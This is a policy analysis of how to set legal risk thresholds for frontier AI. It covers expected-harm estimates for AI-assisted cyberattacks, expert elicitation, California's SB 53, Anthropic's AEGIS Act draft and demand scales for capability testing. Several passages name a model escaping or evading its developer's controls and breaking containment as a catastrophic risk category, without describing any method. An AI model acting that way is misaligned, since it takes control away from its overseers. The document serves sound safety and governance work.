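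If selling the model only to vetted customers cut attackers' use of it to a tenth, the added harm would be $1.4 million. With open weights and an s of 2, it would be $28 million. The multiplier applies only to the added harm, because criminals who can't get the model will carry on as before.

Expected harm is an average, so a 1% chance of losing $1 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $10 million. A government may worry much more about the first. Regulators in other industries often deal with this by setting several limits, with a lower maximum probability for events that would kill more people.

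### Working back to a capability threshold

A company could estimate the harm a model would add, compare it with a risk threshold, and withhold the model if the estimate is too high. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, advise against relying mainly on this method for now. They want companies to set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mostly on the capability thresholds.

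Their reason is that limiting risk directly is better than limiting capabilities, but risk is harder to measure. A company that uses the same unit of harm for cyberattacks and biological weapons can treat the two consistently, while separately chosen capability thresholds might allow far more risk from one than from the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide later that the risk it found is acceptable. But risk is hard to estimate because there have been few AI incidents to learn from, and the information needed is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about possible attackers. A company that wants a low estimate can also choose assumptions that produce one.

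The ransomware example shows how to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. Suppose the limit on added harm is $10 million a year, the model is public, and attackers make 1,500 attempts. Total harm can then be at most $20 million, which means a success rate of at most 6.7%. With vetted customers and an s of 0.1, the success rate could reach about 37% before the added harm exceeded the limit. The company would still have to do the hardest part, which is to work out what test score corresponds to each rate.

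Koessler and colleagues would let the calculation inform a capability threshold but not determine it. A company could keep its existing threshold if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate. They also see a limited direct use for risk thresholds. For example, if an estimate exceeds the threshold, the company could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

Whoever sets the limit has to say which dangers it covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches. Regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, including explosive debris, and later replaced those limits with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. A limit for all cyberattacks should likewise be higher than a limit for ransomware alone.

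The estimate also depends on the baseline, since "without AI" could mean a world with no AI at all or one that already has the models now on sale. Koessler and colleagues warn that if estimates also allowed for models that competitors might release, each company might behave recklessly because it expects the others to. They favor expressing added risk as an absolute amount, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

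### From test scores to dollars

The most detailed method for filling in the formula comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method's six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies them to cyberattacks. Other papers cite the second paper as Barrett et al. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes the method as one of a few that have become a foundation for the field.

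| Step | What the cyber study did |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Picked nine combinations of attacker, target and type of attack |
| 2. Break each scenario into parts | Separated the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, success at each stage and damage per success |
| 3. Estimate the harm without AI | Used past incidents and statistics, with an expert checking each scenario |
| 4. Choose tests that indicate how much AI could help | Used Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks |
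| 5. Estimate how each part changes as test scores rise | Asked human experts about one scenario and simulated experts about all nine |
| 6. Combine the estimates | Sampled from them repeatedly to get a range for yearly damage |

The lists of attackers, targets and attacks give 560 possible combinations, far too many to model. Murray and colleagues favour those that have been common and drop implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence site. They admit that this could miss new kinds of attack, but think that is tolerable for estimates only a year ahead.

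The people making the estimate also have to decide how finely to divide an attack into stages. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and narrow stages are easier to match with tests. But a long list of stages can leave out routes that a real attacker would use. Experts may also imagine different versions of the attack, which would make it wrong to multiply their answers together.

To check whether reviewers examined the baseline figures, Murray and colleagues gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of data.

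### Asking the experts

The method relies on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting estimates from specialists, because no formula converts a hacking score into a number of ransomware attacks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how experts look at a task that a model can solve and estimate how likely attackers with that model would be to complete a particular stage of an attack. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried this for a single stage.

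The experts assume that the task is about the hardest the model can manage, meaning that the model solves this task and easier ones more than nine times in ten but usually fails at harder ones. For each question, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They answer alone, discuss the results as a group, and then answer alone again.

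A computer fits a curve to each expert's answers. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the average of the curve is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the ends of the curve and m is its peak. If the curve runs from 10 to 90 attackers and peaks at 20, the average is 30. Multiplying the experts' best guesses would therefore often give too low an answer, because a high value can be much further from the best guess than a low one.

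The computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks one expert, draws a value for each part of the formula from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a range of possible totals, which analysts can use to estimate, for example, the chance of damage above $1 billion. Murray and colleagues warn that their version probably underestimates risk where rare disasters cause most of the harm, because the curves describe uncertainty about the average rather than how much individual attacks vary.

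For the cyber study, the researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine considered only ransomware attacks against small firms, but each still had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds, covering ten parts of the formula at five levels of AI capability. One gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

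Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, because covering nine scenarios would have taken far more of the human experts' time. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage per success were each 70% lower, total harm would be 97% lower (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.03). The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

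No one has compared either group's estimates with what attackers later did, so the human estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable model, which makes little sense when the stronger model can do everything the weaker one can. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time increased the estimated harm, but Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

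The link to test scores is also useful only for a short time, because once models can solve every task, the method gives the same estimate for all of them, however much they differ in other ways. The study based its current level of AI on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 55% of the Cybench tasks in 2025. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled the test out because the top score was about 93%.

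### A worked estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues use the formula to estimate how much harm Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. They start with an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime without AI causes about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes spending on defence but leaves out theft of intellectual property. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report a crime, and the FBI's figure doesn't cover the whole world.

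They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and make assumptions about how many extra attempts AI would cause and how often those would succeed. These assumptions are their own, except for the 60% success rate against large organisations, which comes from Mythos Preview completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. They did not use expert elicitation or Monte Carlo simulation for this estimate.

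| Attack | Attempts a year without AI | Success without AI | Harm per success | Extra attempts | Success of extra attempts | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 10% | $20,000 | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | 15% | 20% | $15.0 billion |
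| Ransomware, small firms | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large organisations | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft, large organisations | 25,000 | 50% | $4 million | 10% | 60% | $6.0 billion |
| Four kinds of elite attack | 3,272 | 10–20% | $50 million to $10 billion | 2–5% | 1% or less | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | | | $67.9 billion |

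For phishing, 20% more attempts means 16 million, of which 12% succeed at $10,000 each. This comes to $19.2 billion.

Anterola and colleagues compare the total with $1 billion, a figure they borrow from SB 53. To bring the added harm down to that level, safeguards would have to cut attackers' use of the model to

$1 billion / $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

of what it would be with public access. The comparison is loose, because the law's figure is for damage from one incident and theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

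They also estimate the multiplier for each release condition by considering how many attackers would get access, how much of the model's ability they could use, how fast they could work, and how often they would avoid detection. They multiply these four factors and add an allowance for leaks. For vetted customers, the multiplier is 0.001 for low-skilled criminals but 0.09 for the most capable states, which could pose as legitimate companies. The results scale directly with the baseline:

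| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm, $100 billion baseline | Added harm, $500 billion baseline | Added harm, $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
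| Vetted customers | 0.001–0.09 | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The 1.5% limit varies from about 7% to 0.7% across the range of baselines. The added harm from public access is far above $1 billion in every column. Selling only to vetted customers keeps the added harm below $1 billion, but this result depends on multipliers that nobody has measured. If all the multipliers were a little over three times higher, the added harm would pass $1 billion on the central baseline.

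### What moves the total

The calculation counts only the extra attempts. It assumes that existing criminals get no better at attacking people, although many of them would presumably use the model too. If their success rates rose to those of the extra attempts in the first six rows, the total would rise by about $96 billion to $164 billion, and the limit on exposure would fall to about 0.6%. Expected harm from vetted access would still be below $1 billion on the central baseline, at about $0.8 billion, but would exceed $1 billion on the highest baseline.

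The estimate also omits defenders' use of AI, which could make it too high. Anterola and colleagues think AI would help defenders most against phishing, fraud and other common crimes, which make up about 73% of the total. But even if defenders cancelled all the added harm from these crimes, about $18 billion would remain.

Most of that $18 billion depends on treating success on the cyber range as success against a large organisation, even though the range has no defenders. Anterola and colleagues also multiply stage probabilities from the cyber study's ransomware scenario:

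0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.084

This gives a success rate of 8.4%, a seventh of the 60% they use. They don't resolve the disagreement. With the lower rate, the two rows for large organisations would add about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion, and the total would be about $52 billion.

The total depends only slightly on the one test result in the calculation. The added harm is $55.9 billion with GPT-5.5's 2 completions in 10 runs, and would still be $49.9 billion with none. A weaker model would probably also cause less phishing and fraud, but the calculation includes no test of those abilities, so the phishing and fraud rows stay the same.

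Nobody could therefore use these figures to set a capability threshold the way Koessler and colleagues recommend. With public access, even a model that never completes the range has an expected harm of about fifty times the $1 billion limit, so no score on the range is low enough to meet it. Anterola and colleagues don't base their threshold of one full completion on the dollar figures, and say it would still apply if those figures changed.

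## Can a legal threshold rest on expected harm?

An estimate of expected harm can help a company decide whether to release a model publicly or only to vetted customers, even if the estimate is several times too high or too low. A rough estimate is not enough for a legal threshold, because a company and a regulator may bring different estimates to court, and the judge needs some way to tell which is more accurate.

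### How errors multiply

Suppose we know the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success only to within a factor of three each. If all three estimates are three times too low, their product is 27 times too low. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined error is usually smaller. For k quantities, each uncertain by a factor of f, it is roughly

f^√k

which is about 6.7 when f and k are both 3. Dividing an attack into stages adds more quantities. If each is uncertain by a factor of two, the combined error grows like this:

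| Quantities multiplied | Combined error if the errors are independent | Combined error if all are in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 6 | 5.5 times | 64 times |
| 9 | 8 times | 512 times |

Real errors probably fall between the last two columns, because an expert who overrates attackers at one stage is likely to overrate them at others.

The cyber estimate by Anterola and colleagues shows the problem on a small scale. Changing two of its stage probabilities within plausible limits moves the estimated chance of a successful attack on a large organisation from about 5% to 12%. Their cyber range estimate of the same chance is 60%. Part of the gap may arise because the stage probabilities come from ransomware attacks on small firms, and those attacks tend to fail at different points from attempts to take over a whole network.

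A large error doesn't matter if the estimate is far enough from the limit. Anterola and colleagues make a strong claim only about public access, where their estimate is 68 times the $1 billion they compare it with.

### Too few catastrophes to check against

Analysts can check an estimate of common fraud against police reports and insurance claims, but catastrophes are too rare to check estimates this way. By the same arithmetic as for test runs, analysts would need 299 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the chance was below 1% a year. Thirty such years would only rule out a chance above about 10% a year. AI models also change within months, so even a long period without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the next model.

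No one has tested the experts' estimates of AI-assisted attacks in this way either. The nearest evidence is two forecasts of test results, which were wrong in opposite directions. In the laboratory trial with novices, fewer people succeeded without AI than the researchers had expected, and AISI wrongly predicted that no 2026 model would solve its hardened cyber range. Two cases can't show how accurate experts usually are, but in both, the forecasters were predicting the results of tests they had designed themselves, which should be easier than predicting what criminals will do.

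Expected harm is even harder to estimate for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same method and concluded that they could not give a number. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the chance of completing every stage, and the harm is hypothetical. They call the resulting figures "structured expert priors", meaning organised guesses that no data can correct. For cyberattacks, they say, observed frequencies anchor all three quantities. This somewhat overstates the evidence behind their own cyber estimate, since they chose its figures for each kind of attack so that the total would come to $500 billion.

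There is also no suitable test. It would have to be hard enough to separate the best models, be validated by more than one organisation, and cover the whole process from planning to release. No biology test meets all three conditions. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, where models already do well, and none of the candidates considered measures the final delivery stage. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process. In these trials, Claude Opus 4 raised people's scores on written protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just under the limit of 2 Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance.

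Anterola and colleagues describe what a future biology threshold might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would be met, for example, if the chance of success at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, with the increase concentrated in the physical stages. Without that last condition, a model could meet the threshold by helping only with planning. If planning succeeds half the time and everything after it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, perfect planning advice doubles the overall chance of success, but only from 0.05% to 0.1%.

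Even with the condition, this would not be a threshold on expected harm. Doubling a chance of one in a million is much less serious than doubling a chance of one in a hundred, but the ratio is the same in both cases. To calculate expected harm, someone would still have to estimate the original chance, the number of attempts and the number of casualties.

### Which assumptions change the answer

A company that wants to release a model can lower the estimate without changing the model or how it is released. Each change below has some support in the paper by Anterola and colleagues, and each row keeps the changes above it:

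| Assumption changed | Added harm a year with public access |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| Defenders' use of AI cancels the added harm from common crimes | $18 billion |
| Attacks on large organisations succeed 8.4% of the time instead of 60% | $2.8 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion | $0.55 billion |

After three changes, the expected harm from public release falls below $1 billion. A regulator who wanted to stop the release could instead raise the estimate to about $330 billion by assuming that existing criminals also become more successful and that cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion a year. That is about 600 times the lower estimate.

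Expected harm also depends on what the model is compared with. A company could argue that its model adds little risk because a competitor already sells a similar one. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. A series of models could then add a great deal of risk even if each adds only a little to the last. OpenAI avoids this in its biology threshold by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. A law could also fix the comparison date.

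The effect of safeguards is the easiest part of the estimate to exaggerate. Limiting access to vetted customers instead of the public cuts the estimate by a factor of more than 200, but Anterola and colleagues chose the multipliers that produce this reduction. To check a company's multipliers, a reviewer would need to know how often its vetting accepts a false identity, how often users get past its filters and monitoring, and how well it protects accounts and model weights. Stelling and colleagues found no company framework that set a measurable requirement for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users defeat them.

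If a regulator published the attack scenarios, comparison date, test settings and default multipliers in advance, companies could not choose them after seeing the results, and their estimates would be comparable. But if the regulator's assumptions were wrong, every estimate would be wrong in the same way. Independent reviewers could catch unsupported claims about safeguards, though they couldn't supply attack data that doesn't exist. A sensible default would be to give no credit for a safeguard until someone outside the company has measured how well it works.

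### What the statutory figures mean

California's SB 53 includes figures for harm but no calculation of expected harm. Its text, as AGORA reproduces it, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident and involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Anterola and colleagues report the same figures for New York's RAISE Act.

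SB 53 uses these figures to determine which dangers a large developer's safety framework has to cover. The developer still chooses its own capability thresholds. It can break the law by failing to follow its framework, but the state hasn't set a level of risk that it must stay below.

A limit on the harm from one incident can give a different answer from a limit on the yearly total. Suppose one model helps criminals commit 100,000 more frauds a year at $20,000 each, and another creates a 1% yearly chance of a single attack costing $50 billion. (These numbers are invented.)

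| | Expected harm a year | Could one incident exceed $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Model that helps with fraud | $2 billion | No |
| Model that could help with one huge attack | $0.5 billion | Yes |

A yearly limit of $1 billion would stop only the first model, while the definition in SB 53 could cover only the second.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference. Just two of their ten kinds of attack cause more than $1 billion in damage per success on average. These are disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and national-scale compromise, at $10 billion. Public access to Claude Mythos Preview would add this many successes a year:

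(60 × 0.02 × 0.002) + (12 × 0.02 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0026

The three numbers in each bracket are the yearly attempts without AI, the proportion of extra attempts and their chance of success. The result is about one extra success every 380 years. Some attacks of other kinds might also exceed $1 billion, but the table gives only average harm, so it can't show how many. The chance of the kind of incident that SB 53 describes may therefore be quite small even when the estimated harm is $67.9 billion a year.

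SB 53 doesn't specify whether a chance of 1 in 380 a year is "material". A risk threshold needs a probability as well as a severity, because almost any powerful model has some chance, however small, of contributing to more than 50 deaths. A complete threshold might be "no more than one chance in 1,000 a year of an incident that kills more than 50 people" (the 1 in 1,000 is also invented). Legislators may prefer "material" because courts can interpret it case by case, and because few politicians want to defend an acceptable chance of mass death. But developers can't tell from the word how much testing or protection is enough.

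The size of the harm also matters when choosing tests. Anterola and colleagues aim their biology threshold at mass-casualty attacks, so it might miss a model that could help someone kill 100 people, a death toll well above the figure in SB 53.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, would use the same figures for a much more serious step, blocking a model. The government could do this only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above those figures and a judge approved, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. CNA reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

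Independent evaluators would assess the models, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Department of Commerce. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

"Imminent" describes how soon the harm might happen, not how likely it is, so the judge would still have no stated probability to apply. A model's success on a cyber range would show that it could carry out an attack, but the department would also have to argue that someone was about to use it to attack and that the damage would exceed $1 billion. The company could respond with a calculation like the one above that ends at $0.55 billion.

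In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill, and may make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. Under the draft, no agency could suspend a model itself, and only Commerce could ask the court to. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had done.

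thezvi wants the government to be able to halt a model first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI harms can't be undone. The newsletter also objects that the attack on Hugging Face would not have reached the harm threshold, although it plainly deserved reporting. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that no incident the leading AI companies have disclosed has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. This doesn't mean the threshold is impossible to meet, since the draft asks what a model might do next. An earlier break-in could be evidence of that, even if it did little damage.

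Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied that the company took the threshold directly from California law. He said that the threshold would not remove companies' liability or the government's other national security powers, and that the draft separately requires companies to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. If so, the draft would probably have required a report of the Hugging Face attack. Cimino defended a meaningful standard of proof because the power to halt a model could be abused, but he agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

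His reply about reporting is stronger than his reply about where the threshold came from. California uses these figures to decide what companies must plan for, and a figure that suits that purpose may be too high for an emergency halt. In an emergency, it would be easier to prove that a model has a specified dangerous capability and that its safeguards have failed than to prove how much harm to expect. Legislators could still use estimates of expected harm when choosing which capabilities to specify.

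Amodei's legislative outline of 30 November is closer to this approach. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the outline would let the government block training or use when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Someone would still have to set those limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some critics think the outline would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, whatever the limits are.

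### Probabilities in other industries

Company policies don't fill the gap that the laws leave. In their December 2025 assessment of twelve safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues found none that stated the company's risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. xAI gives a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept. Cohere rates the likelihood of various harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA has a scoring formula that includes likelihood, but neither connects its ratings to detailed scenarios.

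Nuclear and aviation regulators use numerical probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 per reactor per year. American and European aviation regulators require failures that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour.

| Source of the figure | Harm or failure | Accepted probability |
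|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | None stated |
| AEGIS Act draft | The same figures, if the risk is imminent | None stated |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None stated |
| US nuclear benchmark | Serious damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
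| Airliner design guidance | A failure that would destroy the aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, which they know from laboratory tests and tens of millions of flights a year. The nuclear industry has less data, but enough to show that some estimates are too optimistic. The world's power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At a rate of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, about two reactors should have suffered it, but the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone damaged five.

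AI has no comparable record. Some of its risks also differ in kind from the failure of a reactor pump, because an attacker looks for the weakest safeguard and changes methods when one fails. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries improved gradually by learning from accidents, which may not be possible if an AI catastrophe is global or irreversible.

Smaller incidents could provide some of the missing data. Anterola and colleagues hope that mandatory reports under the EU's AI Act and SB 53 will improve their estimates, and from 2027 California must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it reviews. But California's definition of a reportable incident excludes most near misses, a kind of event that aviation regulators learn a great deal from.

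## Could a scale of task demands define dangerous capability?

A demand scale rates tasks by how much of some ability or kind of knowledge they require. A model's level on the scale is the point at which it starts to fail. Unlike expected harm, that level doesn't depend on how many people would misuse the model or how much damage they would do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues) introduced 18 such scales and used them to predict which questions a model would get right. The paper was released as a preprint in March 2025, and AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* reports that *Nature* published it in 2026.

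### Rating the questions

Eleven of the scales cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or picking out relevant information. Five cover knowledge, for example of the natural sciences. The remaining two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take to answer. Each scale has a rubric that describes six levels, from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high demand), with three example questions per level.

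OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 public benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. One question about a 58-year-old man was rated 5 for applied sciences (which includes medicine), 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. Each question also has a separate figure for the chance that a guess would be wrong, such as 75% when there are four answer choices.

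The ratings can show that a test measures something other than its name suggests. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. A regulator could run the same check on a biology test before attaching legal duties to its scores.

### From success rates to an ability level

To find a model's ability on one scale, testers plot its success rate at each level of demand. They count only the questions on which no other scale has a higher rating. A question rated 3 for natural sciences and 5 for logic therefore doesn't count towards level 3 of natural sciences, because a model might know the science and fail on the logic. They then fit an S-shaped curve:

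P = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (d − a)))

Here P is the chance of success, d is the demand, a is the model's ability and k is how steeply P falls as d rises. When d equals a, P is one half, so a model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B's ability in natural sciences is 4.3.

An ordinary test score depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama got 62% of the natural-science questions right, but if testers added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, its score would fall below 40%. Its ability would stay at 4.3, because its success rate at each difficulty level wouldn't change. This is useful for a law, since a regulator could replace leaked questions without moving the threshold.

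### How accurate are the ratings?

Five of the researchers rated 900 of the questions themselves, three people to each question, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. They compared the result with GPT-4o's ratings using an index of agreement:

r = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance of random ratings)

The average was 0.86, and Zhou and colleagues treat anything above 0.7 as good. But the index is lenient, because two ratings one level apart still score 0.83. Their variance is 0.5, compared with about 2.9 for random ratings on six levels. An average of 0.86 could mean that GPT-4o was one level off on about four-fifths of the questions, or two levels off on about a fifth. The raters had also worked on the study, and people new to the rubrics might agree less.

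Random errors partly cancel over thousands of questions, but consistent errors don't. If GPT-4o rated every question half a level too high, every model's measured ability would also be half a level too high, and some models would cross a threshold only because of that error.

### Predicting success on new questions

The ratings are more convincing as predictors of results. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to predict success from a question's 18 demand levels and its guessing figure. They compared it with a program that used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) and with a version of Llama trained to predict success from the full text of the question.

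Each figure below is the chance that a program rates a question the model answered correctly above one the model answered incorrectly. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

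The demand levels have the clearest advantage on unfamiliar material, where regulators need predictions. On new benchmarks, the success rates predicted from the demand levels differed from the real ones by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained Llama. The program took four seconds to train, while the Llama version took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

Predictions were worse for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the most capable of the 15, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The new benchmarks also consisted of written questions whose answers a program could check, so the results don't show whether demand levels could predict success in a laboratory or on a computer network.

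### An illustrative threshold

A demand scale could help define thresholds for biological weapons capability, because nobody would have to carry out a dangerous task to rate its demands. Specialists could rate the task in private, and testers could then measure models on harmless questions with similar demands.

Suppose the harmless stand-in task is to read the records of a failed attempt to grow baker's yeast, find the mistake and write a corrected procedure. The task's ratings and the three models' abilities below are invented.

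| Scale | Task demands | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 4 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 3 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Picking out relevant information | 4 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Knowing what it doesn't know | 4 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Average | 3.75 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

If the threshold were an average of 4.5, models A and C would reach it and B would not, although B is the only one that meets every demand. Model A knows more science than B but is bad at noticing when a task is beyond its ability, so its procedure might contain mistakes that it states with confidence. Its average hides this weakness. The harmonic mean, an average that penalises low scores more heavily, still puts A slightly ahead of B, at 4.1 to 4.0.

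A rule that counts a model as dangerous only if it meets every demand would catch only B. But C may be the most dangerous of the three. It falls just short on knowledge, and it might work out the missing facts, look them up or get them from a user who had studied biology. A regulator could set a lower knowledge threshold for models that reason well, but would then have to decide how much reasoning makes up for how much knowledge.

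Meeting every demand doesn't mean a model will usually succeed, either. A model whose ability exactly matched the demand on all four scales would have a 50% chance on each, and if those chances were independent, it would complete the task only about 6% of the time (0.5^4). The true figure is probably higher, because the questions used to measure one ability often make demands on others too.

A threshold could instead use the predicted chance of success on the whole task, say 10%. The prediction program learns from past results how far one ability compensates for another, so the rule doesn't have to specify it. But a 10% threshold needs good predictions for the strongest models on unfamiliar tasks, and the program was much worse at distinguishing o1's successes from its failures on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks.

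### A European proposal for general-purpose models

The closest regulatory proposal uses these demand scales to decide which models count as "general-purpose" under the EU's AI Act. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) set it out in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Neither they nor Zhou and colleagues set a level at which a model counts as dangerous.

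Burden and colleagues select four areas: attention, comprehension and expression, abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They compare rules based on averages with rules that require a model to pass a certain number of areas, and suggest three out of four as one possibility. They leave the choice of threshold to the authorities, but their results show how much depends on it:

| Model | Average ability | Above 3.5? | Above 4? |
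|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Yes | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |

A threshold of 4 would count a distilled model with 14 billion parameters as general-purpose but exclude Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with almost four times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Burden and colleagues say this threshold seems to capture models that people think of as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, but their table gives GPT-4o an average of 3.90. They don't give margins of error for these averages, and they warn that companies could exploit small differences near a threshold.

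The arithmetic and harmonic means were usually within 0.1 of each other for the models tested, because those models had fairly even abilities across these areas. The choice of average may matter more for dangerous tasks, which can depend on one specialised skill.

### Hazardous knowledge and propensities

The existing knowledge scales are too broad to identify dangerous specialist knowledge. Physics, chemistry, biology and astronomy share one scale, so a model could reach level 5 mainly through astronomy and still perform poorly on questions about viruses. Zhou and colleagues invite others to add scales, including ones for safety.

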